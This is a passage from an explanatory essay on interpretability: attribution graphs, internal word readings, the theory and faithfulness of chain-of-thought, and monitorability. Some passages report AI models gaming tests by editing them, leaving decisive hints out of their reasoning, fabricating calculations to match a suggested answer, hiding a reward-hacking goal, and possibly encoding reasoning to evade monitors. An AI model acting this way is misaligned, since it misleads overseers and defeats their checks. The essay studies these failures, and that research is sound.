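The opposite approach is to write the procedure first. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. The exclusive-or network is a smaller example, since someone chose its weights to count the ones and subtract two. Because the procedure in such a network is already known, researchers can use the network to test whether their methods recover it. But a method that succeeds on a compiled network may fail on a trained one, where nothing ensures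 that each step occupies a separate part of the network.

### Which internal states can be put into words

Even without a full account of the steps, researchers might be able to read some of the intermediate results. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal states that a model is ready to express in words. They measured how a small change in a layer's activations would affect what the model writes later, and averaged this over 1,000 texts. If h is the list of activations at one layer, J is the averaged effect on the final layer, and W turns the final layer into scores for tokens, the reading is

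scores = W × norm(J × h)

where norm is a standard rescaling. The highest scores give a list of words that the activations tend to make the model say, now or later. The averaging matters because it picks out states that are generally available for speech, as opposed to ones that happen to lead to a word in one text.

When Claude Opus 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, this reading shows 21, then 42, and then 49 at successively later layers. A pupil's written working would contain the same three numbers, although the model writes only the answer. The reading is an incomplete trace because it shows that the model reached 21 but not how it added 4 and 17. A person following it would have to supply the addition.

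The words also affect what the model does next. When the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, its internal words include "spider" and it answers 8. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, these swaps produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

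At any layer, the patterns for words account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in activations. A small signal can have large effects, so this figure doesn't show how much of the computation is readable or relevant to reasoning. In a further test on 90 questions, the researchers divided the model's representation of the intermediate idea into a part made of word patterns and a larger remainder. Swapping the word patterns changed the answer as predicted 61 per cent of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28 per cent of the time, and 6 per cent when the researchers prevented it from influencing the word patterns.

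Some tasks do not depend on these patterns at all. When Sonnet 4.5 is given a Spanish passage, "Spanish" is among its internal words. After the researchers exchanged it for "French", the model described the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. In another test, the model broke lines of text at about the right width although no numbers appeared among its internal words. Numbers did appear there when it was asked how long a line was. Exchanging them changed its answer, but an exchange of the same kind did not change where it broke the lines.

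To test more generally what depends on the word patterns, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest at each position. The model's performance fell most on questions with an unstated intermediate step, and in the most severe version of the test it got almost none of them right. It did almost as well as before at judging whether a text was positive or negative, picking the odd one out, and answering multiple-choice questions. It also kept more of its maths ability when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly.

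The method covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and attempts to swap number words often failed. The model may handle small numbers by other means, or it may represent them in a form that does not match the words for them. Hugging Face's blog post *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model, but most of the evidence so far concerns Anthropic's own models.

### What the remainder might contain

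The accounts try to reproduce different things, so they can't be ranked by a single number. The table lists the main results side by side.

| Account | How much it reproduces | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Circle procedure for modular addition | 95% of the variation in the network's scores | 79 units that fit poorly, and how the network forms products |
| Replacement model for the 18-layer model | The same next token in 50% of the test cases | Reconstruction errors |
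| Attribution graph for one prompt | The exact output, with the help of error nodes | The origin of the errors and of the attention patterns |
| Circuits in weight-sparse models | A loss of 0.15 on each of 20 simple tasks | Everything else the model does |
| Internal word patterns | At most 10% of the variation in activations | Most routine processing, and how the model gets from one word to the next |

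Part of each remainder may be noise. In the trained addition network it probably is, because the network improves when researchers remove what the procedure doesn't mention. Earlier in training, however, the remainder included memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues found that the network first memorised the training pairs, until about round 1,400. Over the next 8,000 rounds, it gradually developed the circle procedure while keeping the memorised answers, and it still failed on new pairs. The memorised answers faded only after that. Anyone who found the circle procedure during the middle period would have been right about it, but the memorised answers left in the remainder explained why the network still failed on new pairs.

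The remainder can also contain what a researcher wants to explain. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software, using scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. In the graph, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see features related to refusal but could not trace how the model had recognised the request. Unusual prompts are likely to have this problem because researchers train transcoders mainly on ordinary text.

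Overall scores hide such cases, as they hid the swaps in the exclusive-or network. An account can match a model on 99.99 per cent of prompts and still omit what the model does on the remaining one in 10,000.

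## Written chains of thought as traces

Anyone can read a written chain of thought without the special tools needed to extract an attribution graph from a model. But it is a trace of the model's computation only to the extent that the computation goes through the written text.

### What one token passes on to the next

The forward pass behind a single token may involve billions of operations, but a choice among 50,000 tokens carries less than 16 bits of information. The text therefore records results that later passes can use. If a model writes that three coffees at £2.40 each come to £7.20, the text shows the total but not how the model calculated it.

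Later passes can use activations from earlier positions as well as the words themselves, but this information can only move upwards through the layers. Layer 10 can use what layer 9 computed at an earlier token, but a result that first appears in the top layer can't reach the bottom layer unless the model writes it down. In the 2024 essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, nostalgebraist calls the text a bottleneck for this reason. In a long calculation where each step depends on the one before, whatever a later step needs has to pass through the text.

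### Why long calculations need written steps

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long its input is, and this limits how many steps it can do one after another in a single pass. Suppose five coloured cups stand in a row, and a list of instructions gives the next two to swap. A person can follow the list by writing down the order after each swap:

1. Start with red, green, blue, yellow, white.
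2. Swap the first and third to get blue, green, red, yellow, white.
3. Swap the second and third to get blue, red, green, yellow, white.

Only 120 orders are possible, so the person has little to remember, but each line depends on the line above. A device that works like this is called a *finite automaton*, which has a fixed number of states and moves from one to another with each symbol it reads.

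Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked how much a transformer gains from writing intermediate tokens. Earlier proofs had shown that without these tokens, a transformer can solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup>, the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve with "and", "or", "not" and majority gates, if the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* explains that the usual proof replaces each part of a transformer with a small circuit and joins the circuits together. Because the number of layers is fixed, the depth of the whole circuit is fixed too.

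Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some finite automata, including the one for five cups, are too hard for this class. If they are right, no transformer can track the cups through arbitrarily long lists in a single pass. The table shows what written steps add, assuming standard conjectures of this kind.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can do |
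|---|---|
| None | Solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| About log n | Slightly more at best, and still not find out whether one point in a network of one-way streets can be reached from another |
| About n | Imitate any finite automaton |
| About n<sup>2</sup> | Solve the one-way street problem |
| Any fixed power of n | Solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time |

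For a list of 1,000 swaps, log n is about ten steps, far fewer than one per swap. Merrill and Sabharwal's general result, for t written steps where t is at least n, is roughly

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t<sup>2</sup>)

TIME(t) is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, and CoT(t) is the set that some transformer can solve by writing t tokens. Every problem in TIME(t) is also in CoT(t), and a Turing machine can solve every problem in CoT(t) in at most about t<sup>2</sup> steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

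The proof of the lower bound uses a transformer that imitates a Turing machine by writing one token per step. Each token records the symbol the machine writes and the direction it moves. Suppose the machine starts at square 0, writes A and moves right, writes B and moves right, then writes C and moves left. To find the symbol the machine reads next, the transformer adds up the moves (1 + 1 − 1 = 1), finds the last time the machine was at square 1, and looks up what it wrote there, which is B.

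Attention complicates this because it averages the moves instead of adding them. The machine is at square 1 after one move and again after three, but the average move is 1 the first time and 1/3 the second. Merrill and Sabharwal pair each average with 1 divided by the number of moves, which gives (1, 1) and (1/3, 1/3). Both pairs point in the same direction, so they become equal once the transformer rescales them to the same length.

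The design resembles Turing's forgetful worker, who leaves a note before each break and needs nothing else to continue. The design assumes an idealised kind of attention and a slightly unusual form of rescaling. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* cites a 2026 proof that ordinary attention is also enough to imitate any Turing machine if the number of written steps is unlimited.

These theorems concern what a transformer could do with suitable weights. Training may not find those weights, so a chain can be necessary in practice even where no theorem requires one. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, point out that parity, or whether a string contains an odd number of ones, is in TC<sup>0</sup>, so the theorems do not rule out a transformer solving it without written steps. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026),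 in *Opening the Black Box*, nevertheless list parity among the problems that a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve without them. In experiments, transformers do seem to need written steps for parity and multiplication.

There is also direct evidence that trained models use their own text as memory. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), shallow transformers got much better at modular addition of a long list of numbers when they wrote out the running total. Pan and colleagues describe work that found "iteration heads", attention components that look up the most recent written result. In a counting task, for example, one attends to "Step 4" to produce "Step 5".

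### Why necessary steps can still mislead

The theory requires the text to carry information from one pass to the next, but that information need not be in the plain meaning of the words. A model could assign a city to each of the 120 orders of the cups and write "Lisbon, Cairo, Oslo" as it went through the list. Later passes could decode the cities to get the right final order. The model would need the chain, but a person without the code would learn nothing from it. A model could also write the right orders with false reasons for them, such as "blue is now first because blue is the lightest colour". The answer would still depend on the orders, but not on the reasons.

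Even meaningless text can help a model. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, an essay from July 2026, mentions a 2024 experiment in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain. William Merrill, who helped run it, told the magazine that nothing guarantees a chain is meaningful. But nostalgebraist points out that models learn to use dots only with special training. Identical dots also cannot record the order of the cups for the next pass. They let the model do more computation in parallel but don't lengthen the sequence of dependent steps.

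If a problem needs many steps in sequence and a model reliably solves it, the written chain of thought must carry intermediate results in some form, which is a good reason to look for them there. Some of its sentences may still be false, and this reasoning does not apply to easy problems, which a model can solve in a single pass.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The clearest known conflict between a model's computation and its own description of it comes from a simple addition problem. An attribution graph showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the sum at around 92, separately finding that it ends in 5, and combining the two results. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares this method with the model's own explanation.

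When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the method children learn at school, in which one adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Both methods give 95. A person who followed the model's description would get the right answer every time, but would never estimate the total and would carry a digit that does not appear in Anthropic's account of the computation.

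Anthropic suggests that a model learns to explain arithmetic and to do it through different parts of training. It learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people have written. It has to learn to do arithmetic in its activations without such examples, so it develops its own methods. If this is right, there is no reason to expect the explanation to match the computation, because training never compared them.

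Anthropic's method captures only part of what the model computes, so it cannot rule out something resembling carrying. But Ameisen and colleagues' experiments suppressing the last-digit features are good evidence that the model uses them.

The case is also easy to over-interpret because the model gave its explanation after the answer, so the passes that produced 95 could not have used it. If the model had first written "6 and 9 make 15, so carry the 1", later passes could have used the carried digit. The sentence could then have been part of the calculation, although it would not explain how earlier passes produced "15".

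Anthropic also examined chains of this kind. When the model worked on a problem involving the square root of 0.64, its features showed an intermediate calculation of the square root of 64, which matched its written steps. When asked for the cosine of a large number, which it cannot easily compute, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation of which the researchers found no sign. When the user suggested a final answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from it. For example, if the last step is to multiply the cosine by 5 and the user has suggested 4, the model chooses 0.8 as the cosine because that gives 4, but the chain presents 0.8 as the result of a calculation.

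### Whether chains mention what changed the answer

In the cosine example, the researchers could look inside the model. Most tests of written chains work without that access. They add something to the question that should be irrelevant and, if the answer changes, check whether the chain mentions the addition.

In an early test of this kind, Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered the options in the example multiple-choice questions so that the right answer was always in the same position. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The chains never mentioned the position and gave detailed arguments for whichever option the model had chosen.

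Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to *reasoning models*, which are language models trained to write long chains of thought before they answer. They added a hint, such as "the answer is C", to questions that the model would often answer differently without it. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025.

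*Lie to Me* (2026) later found a much higher figure for DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged the hint in 74.8 per cent of the cases where the hint had influenced its answer. The paper suggests three reasons for the difference: its hints were more explicit, the company that ran the model may have updated it, and the program that judged the chains accepted a wider range of statements as acknowledgement. Such percentages therefore depend on the hints and the judge as well as the model, and only comparisons within one study mean much.

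*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models mention misleading cues significantly more often than other language models do, across several types of cue, and suggests that training with rule-based rewards encourages this. Pavel Izmailov, who was on Anthropic's original reasoning-model team, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to write faithful chains. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so it favours a chain that leads to the right answer whether or not the chain describes how the model got there.

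Hint tests can show that a chain leaves out a cause, but they do not show that the rest of it is false. For example, a model might rule out A and D with a correct calculation, then choose between B and C based on the hint. Its chain may describe the calculation accurately and omit the hint. A high score is also limited evidence, because a chain can mention a hint without describing how the hint affected the answer.

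### What happens when someone follows the text

A more direct way to test a human-executable trace is to execute it. Barez and colleagues describe chains that fail this test. In one, a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. It gives the longest side as 16 cm, then later uses the correct length, 13 cm, in the sum without mentioning the change. A person following the steps would add 5, 12 and 16 to get 33 cm, but the model answers 30 cm, so the 13 came from something outside the written steps. On hard competition problems, models have also made logically unsound leaps and still reached the right solution.

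Individual steps of an argument in ordinary language are hard to judge, so Stechly and colleagues (2025), from Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University, used a formal task. They trained models on search traces, which list the steps a search program takes to reach a solution. A computer can check whether each step follows the program's rules and separately check the solution, which makes it possible to find right answers that follow invalid traces.

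Quanta Magazine reports that the models produced such answers even after training only on correct traces. Replacing the correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not make the models worse at the task. Kambhampati compares intermediate tokens to words that people mumble to jog their memory, where the choice of words matters little as long as they bring up something useful.

This result is strong evidence against treating a well-formed chain as a record of the computation, but weaker evidence that chains never carry intermediate results. If an irrelevant trace works as well as a correct one, the models in this experiment probably did not need the trace to store the state of the search. They may have found solutions within single passes, or used the extra tokens in a way unrelated to their usual meaning. A model tracking five cups through a thousand swaps could do neither, unless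 its text recorded the cups' positions in some code.

Quanta Magazine also describes a 2025 study of openly available reasoning models in which 30 to 60 per cent of the written steps had minimal effect on the answers to maths questions. Deleting half the steps hardly reduced accuracy. Some of the deleted steps could still have been true, just as a student's second check of a sum can be correct even though removing it wouldn't change the result.

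### Tests that change what they measure

Other researchers alter a model's chain and check whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023) corrupted chains in several ways and found that larger models' answers depended less on the text. They suggested that this apparent decline in faithfulness has a harmless explanation, because larger models can answer more questions without written steps and so need them less.

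nostalgebraist explains what is odd about the test by imagining a machine that takes control of a person's voice. Someone asks which language people in Paris speak. The machine makes the person say that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian, then switches off just before the last word. If the person says "French", they contradict the explanation, and the experimenter marks them as unfaithful. To count as faithful, they would have to give an answer they know is wrong.

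Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, found evidence that models respond similarly to such tests. They studied how GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, adds two three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, its chain adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, and finally 5 to get 546. They wrote 256 chains in this format and altered one number in each. For example, they replaced "511 + 30" with "611 + 30" and checked whether the model continued with 641 or 541.

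On average, the model followed the altered number 39.3 per cent of the time. Even when it only had to copy the final sum into its answer, it copied the altered sum about half the time and gave the original one in the rest. Taken alone, these results suggest that the model doesn't use much of the arithmetic it writes, but a careful person might also have written 541 after noticing that the altered number didn't match the correct 511, which was still there at the end of the previous addition.

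The researchers then let the model continue freely after an altered step. They labelled a random sample of 60 continuations by hand and had a language model label all 3,072, with the following results.

| Continuation after the altered step | 60 chains, labelled by people | 3,072 chains, labelled by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the mistake and corrected it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Carried the mistake through to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
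| Added an unnecessary step that led back to the right answer | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Gave the right answer although the written steps led elsewhere | 13.3% | 6.0% |

In the first two rows, the model appears to use the written steps to compute the answer. In the last two, it appears to have computed the answer already and to write steps that lead to it. In one chain for 252 + 175, an altered step added 500, and the model then subtracted 325 to reach the correct sum, 427. The first row is ambiguous because a model that had already computed the answer could also detect that the altered number did not fit.

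Kang and colleagues tested whether the alteration itself changed the model's method. They recorded the model's attention patterns on other problems with no altered steps, then forced it to use those patterns on the altered chains. At the step they examined, the model followed the altered number 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 21.1 per cent when its attention was not fixed. With patterns recorded from other altered runs, it followed the altered number 14.7 per cent of the time, so fixing the patterns did not by itself cause the increase.

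The model evidently relies less on a number in the chain when it looks wrong, but it may use that number for the next addition when nobody has tampered with the chain. A test that inserts mistakes can therefore understate how important a chain normally is, which could also affect the earlier question decomposition experiments that inserted mistakes. The 73.3 per cent figure is not the true one either, since forcing a model to use attention patterns from other problems also interferes with it. The experiment also covers only simple sums, which the model may be able to solve without any written steps.

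### The dispute over chains as explanations

Barez and colleagues argue that a written chain is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They call a chain faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and they include all the relevant causes. The triangle calculation is unfaithful because one step is wrong, and so is a chain that omits a decisive hint. To test whether the answer depends on a step, they suggest replacing the step with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, it did not depend on that step.

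"Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability" accepts that a chain of thought can give useful insight into how a model does a particular task even if it leaves out a great deal and its sentences don't each correspond to one event inside the network. It objects to people trusting chains without checking them. In a sample of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, it estimates that 244 presented them as a way to interpret the model. The share was 16 of 42 among papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 among those on autonomous systems. In a hypothetical example, a self-driving car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign. If the car's written reasoning reports no obstacles ahead, engineers may look for the fault in the wrong place.

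nostalgebraist agrees that chains leave things out and sometimes mislead, but thinks that the experiments support a much narrower conclusion than people draw from them. To find out whether a chain reflects how a model reached its answer, one would have to know how it did so, and in general nobody does. The experiments test something easier, which is whether the answer depends on the chain alone.

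A written chain of thought can be accurate even if altering it doesn't change the model's answer, because the model may have worked out the answer in one pass before reporting its reasoning. Altering a misleading chain can still change the answer if the answer depends on a code hidden in the words. People also leave out causes when they explain their decisions, but we don't usually dismiss their explanations as worthless.

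The essay appeared before Anthropic traced how a model added 36 and 59. In that case, researchers could compare the model's description with at least part of its computation, and the description was wrong. This weakens the claim that nobody can make the comparison, but the claim is still true for most answers. nostalgebraist has also withdrawn the essay's account of Turpin and colleagues' experiment as confused, but maintains the conclusion.

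The essay's best argument compares chains with replacement models. A transcoder only approximates the layers it replaces, and its features need labels that may be wrong. A written chain is part of the system's ordinary operation, so it doesn't need to be approximated, and it is already in a language people can read. Researchers do not give up on features when they alter one and another part of the network compensates, and nostalgebraist thinks they should be equally patient with chains.

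Written chains of thought are comparable to replacement models as evidence about a network's computation, but they are weaker as traces, because a replacement model is built to reproduce the computation within a forward pass and a chain is not. Still, when a chain includes every carry in a sum, a person can produce each line from the lines above, so the chain is a human-executable procedure for the sum. The text alone cannot show whether the model follows the same procedure.

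Some of the disagreement comes from treating justification and causation as the same thing. Kang and colleagues give the example of someone who has to show their work for 4 + 7, remembers that the answer is 11, and writes the steps afterwards. The steps justify the answer but did not produce it. Justification may be all a reader wants from a mathematical proof, because the proof is valid or invalid however the model found it. But when a model decides on a loan or a diagnosis, a sound argument that played no part in the decision could conceal the actual reason for it.

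### Monitoring without a complete account

A chain can also be useful as a warning. *Monitorability* is how well a person or program can detect what a model is doing by reading its chain. Suppose a model is asked to fix a faulty program but instead changes the test so that the program passes. If its chain contains the sentence "it would be easier to edit the test", a monitor can flag the change, even if the sentence doesn't explain how the model came up with the idea or why it chose this over fixing the program.

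A chain of thought can therefore be faithful without being monitorable, and the reverse is also possible. A chain in a private code might record every intermediate result correctly and still be useless to a monitor. The one fact that a monitor needs might also appear in a chain full of redundant and partly false steps. In August 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued similarly that chains can be informative despite what they omit.

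Repetition also helps a monitor. If a model's chains mention a hint it used only 25 per cent of the time, a monitor who reads a single chain will usually miss the hint's influence. But if the model uses similar hints in 20 separate answers, and each chain has an independent 25 per cent chance of mentioning one, the chance that none mentions one is 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.3 per cent. A monitor who reads all 20 chains would almost certainly discover that the model uses hints, but would still be unable to explain most of the individual answers. The calculation fails if the omissions are systematic, for example because training has taught the model never to mention hints.

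Task difficulty also matters. Emmons and colleagues (2025) argue that models struggle to evade monitors when they need the chain to do the task. This fits the theory of written steps, because a model that cannot finish a calculation in one pass has to write something down. Kang and colleagues cite this work as evidence that chains matter more for harder tasks, but expect some after-the-fact justification even there, since each step may be easy.

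The theory still allows for a hidden code, and nostalgebraist expects one to develop if training puts enough pressure on a model not to reveal its real reasoning. Without such pressure, a model has good reason to use ordinary language, which it already handles well. In an example of what such pressure might conceal, Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude to exploit the biases of the programs that score models during training. The model was reluctant to admit this goal when asked, but the researchers found features for it in the model's activations. A monitor that relied on the model's own statements might have missed the goal.

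Monitoring also requires access to the text. OpenAI has kept the original chains of its reasoning models private since 2024, and Quanta Magazine reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. Outsiders therefore depend largely on developers' own accounts of monitorability, including OpenAI's 2026 reporting on GPT-6 Astra. When an OpenAI model solved a well-known geometry problem in May 2026, the company published a summary of the model's chain that two experts had rewritten with another model's help. Mathematicians can check the proof without the original chain, but they have to rely on the summary to learn which approaches the model tried and abandoned.

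## When a trace that can be followed gives understanding

A person can follow every step of a trace without seeing how the network works, just as a mathematician can check every line of a proof without seeing why the theorem is true. In Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a person likewise follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols without learning Chinese. A test for understanding therefore has to require more than following the steps, although one well-known proposal requires only that a person be able to do them in a reasonable time.

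### Simulatability and models that outperform people

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separates three things people mean when they call a model transparent. A model is *simulatable* if a person can contemplate all of it at once, which Lipton takes to mean they could step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, weight and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training method, for example whether anyone can prove that it will settle on a single solution.

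Simulatability has two versions. In one, a person can hold the whole model in their head, and in the other, they can run it quickly by hand. A large model may meet only the second standard. For example, a decision tree with twenty levels of yes-or-no questions can have more than a million endpoints, too many to hold in one's head, but a person can reach any of them by answering twenty questions.

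Lipton admits that "reasonable time" is subjective, but thinks human limits keep the plausible range to a few orders of magnitude. (In the worksheet experiment with small models, people seemed to reach their limit at around 100 operations.) He concludes that no type of model is interpretable by nature. A linear model with thousands of inputs, or a very long list of rules, may be less transparent than a small neural network.

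He also notices that some arguments against opaque models seem to rule out any model that matches or surpasses people at complex tasks. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, a post on an AI safety forum, turns this into an objection to simulatability:

1. If a model is simulatable, a person can step through its procedure in reasonable time and reach the same decisions.
2. A person who does this performs as well as the model.
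3. So no model that outperforms people is simulatable.

A commenter found a gap in the argument. Training might discover a very simple rule that nobody had noticed but that people could learn to use. Suppose a model finds that the product of two routine blood measurements predicts a disease better than any doctor does. Once doctors have the formula, they can do just as well, so the model was both better than people and simulatable. The commenter added that deep learning doesn't work this way, which seems right for large networks.

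### Running an algorithm from blank paper

The forum post proposes a different test, which it calls *theory simulatability*. A person studies an algorithm for a few hours, then has to run it with a pen and blank paper, without access to the algorithm but with as much time as they like. Removing access stops them from copying out the weights.

Monte Carlo tree search, a method that programs use to choose moves in games, passes this test. It works as follows:

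1. Starting from the current position, follow moves that have done well so far, with some preference for neglected ones, until reaching a position that is not yet on record.
2. Record the new position and play from there to the end of the game with random moves.
3. Add the result to the record of every position along the way.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, then play the move that the search has tried most often.

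Someone could learn these instructions in an hour and carry them out on paper, although a single move might take months. A large network fails the test because nobody can memorise its weights in a few hours. The post's author says that after an hour with the weights of an image classifier, a person still couldn't classify new pictures unless the network was tiny.

The commenters pointed out that large decision trees fail too, even though people often cite decision trees as the model of an interpretable system. The post discusses a method that penalises a network during training if a decision tree needs many questions to imitate it. The resulting trees agree with their networks in about 85 to 90 per cent of cases. When a commenter asked how to interpret the network in the remaining cases, the author had no good answer.

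Another commenter suggested that a network could pass if the person has the training data. The person could learn the training program instead of the weights, and then retrain the network on paper. The author replied that this makes the training procedure transparent but not the model, and that the person would have to memorise all the data.

Networks that learn a board game by playing against themselves are an exception to the point about data, because they need none beyond the rules. A person could memorise a short training program, including its random number generator and starting value, and follow it to reproduce every weight. This could easily take longer than the age of the universe, but the test has no time limit. The network would pass, but the person would still not know why it ranks one move above another.

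### Compressibility and Kt complexity

One commenter thought the real difference between tree search and a large network was *compressibility*, since tree search has a short description and a large network apparently doesn't. The commenter doubted that the test was about simulation, because a person with enough paper can simulate any program that a Turing machine can run.

The standard measure of compressibility is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. It ignores running time, so it can count something as highly compressible even if nobody could find or use the short version in the time available. The discussion therefore arrived at *Kt complexity*, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin devised:

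Kt(x) = min<sub>p</sub> [len(p) + log<sub>2</sub> t(p)]

Here p is any program that outputs x, len(p) is its length in bits, and t(p) is the number of steps it takes.

As a small example, exclusive-or can be extended to ten inputs, so that the output is 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1. The full list of outputs has 1,024 bits. One program stores the list and prints it. Another goes through the possible inputs, counts the ones in each, and prints 1 if the count is odd. Suppose the first program's instructions take 20 bits and the second's take 100.

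| Program | Length in bits | Steps | log<sub>2</sub> of steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print the stored list | 1,044 | 1,024 | 10 | 1,054 |
| Count the ones | 100 | 10,240 | 13.3 | 113.3 |

The Kt complexity of the list is therefore at most 113.3. If someone had filled in the list by tossing a coin, almost certainly no program would be much better than the one that stores it.

The logarithm makes storing an answer and searching for it add about the same number of bits. Suppose a padlock has a code of 20 binary digits. A program that tries every code is 20 bits shorter than one that contains the code, but it may need about a million (2<sup>20</sup>) attempts, and the logarithm of that number adds the 20 bits back.

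However, this measure gives too little weight to time for a person working by hand. A language model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each takes 1.6 trillion bits to write down. The 200 billion operations for one token would take a person more than 6,000 years, but they add less than 38 bits, fewer than a five-letter word takes to store. The measure also gives the wrong result for the network that learned a game from its own play, because the network's training program might fit on a few pages, and even 10<sup>23</sup> steps of training would add only about 76 bits.

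*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes measuring how good an explanation is by its description length. It also identifies the same weakness, which is that standard complexity assumes unlimited computing power and is therefore a poor model of human beings.

### The conjecture that people can understand what networks learn

A short description is also useless to a reader who doesn't know the concepts it uses. The full arithmetic trace uses only familiar steps and proves what the network outputs, but it is too long to explain why. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention zero-knowledge proofs as a more extreme case of proof without understanding. These are cryptographic methods of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing why.

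They expect a good explanation of a network to be readable by people and relatively short. Its length should grow less than proportionally with the number of weights and should not depend on the number of possible inputs. This still permits some very long explanations. For a network with 100 billion weights, an explanation whose length grew with the square root of the number of weights would have about 316,000 symbols, the length of a short book. One whose length grew as the number of weights divided by its logarithm would also satisfy the condition, but would have 2.7 billion symbols.

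Whether readable explanations exist is a separate question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a conjecture called the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable kind of intelligence, given enough time, good explanations and aids to memory. The weak form is that people can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw an analogy with universal computation, in which one universal Turing machine can imitate any other. Perhaps one kind of mind can similarly understand any other of comparable complexity.

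Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the conjecture as something interpretability research needs, because researchers cannot succeed in explaining a network to people if most of what matters in it is beyond human understanding. They give no argument that the conjecture is true, and they leave the definition of "comparable complexity" to future work.

The procedure recovered from the modular addition network shows that training can produce an algorithm people understand. Some researchers conjecture that networks converge on the same concepts as they become more capable. This would help people understand the networks if people shared those concepts, but there are several reasons to doubt the conjecture.

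A network may use many concepts that people do not have. People could learn some of them with effort, as a medical student learns to see a fracture in an X-ray. Others may be what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call *alien concepts*, which nobody could ever learn. If a network depends on many of these, the conjecture is false.

A network might also combine ordinary concepts in a way that nobody can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that networks may rely partly on memorised answers and collections of faulty rules of thumb. Suppose a network's answers come from 10,000 small rules that all affect one another. A person might understand any rule they looked at and still not understand how the rules work together.

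The comparison with Turing machines is also weaker than it looks. A Turing machine can imitate a more complicated one because it handles only one small step at a time. If understanding requires seeing how a large number of steps fit together, a person with unlimited paper and time may still not understand the computation.

### Proofs that nobody can survey

Mathematicians had a similar argument about the four-colour theorem. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed that the smallest map needing a fifth colour would have to contain one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then took more than 1,000 hours to show that none of these arrangements could occur in such a map, so no map needs a fifth colour.

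The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko (1979), in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, argued that this was a new kind of proof:

1. A traditional proof is *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can read it from beginning to end and check it.
2. No mathematician has surveyed the computer's part of the four-colour proof.
3. Confidence in the theorem therefore depends partly on evidence that the computer and its program worked properly.
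4. This evidence is empirical, so accepting the theorem as proved changes what counts as a proof.

Tymoczko imagined a community of Martians with a brilliant mathematician named Simon. Simon's results are so reliable that the Martians accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that citing a computer's result resembled this.

Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied in 1980 that surveyability helps people check a proof but isn't part of what makes something a proof. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a version of the four-colour theorem's proof in which a program checked every logical inference. This version is excellent evidence that the theorem is true, but it is no easier to survey and doesn't give people a better idea of why four colours are enough.

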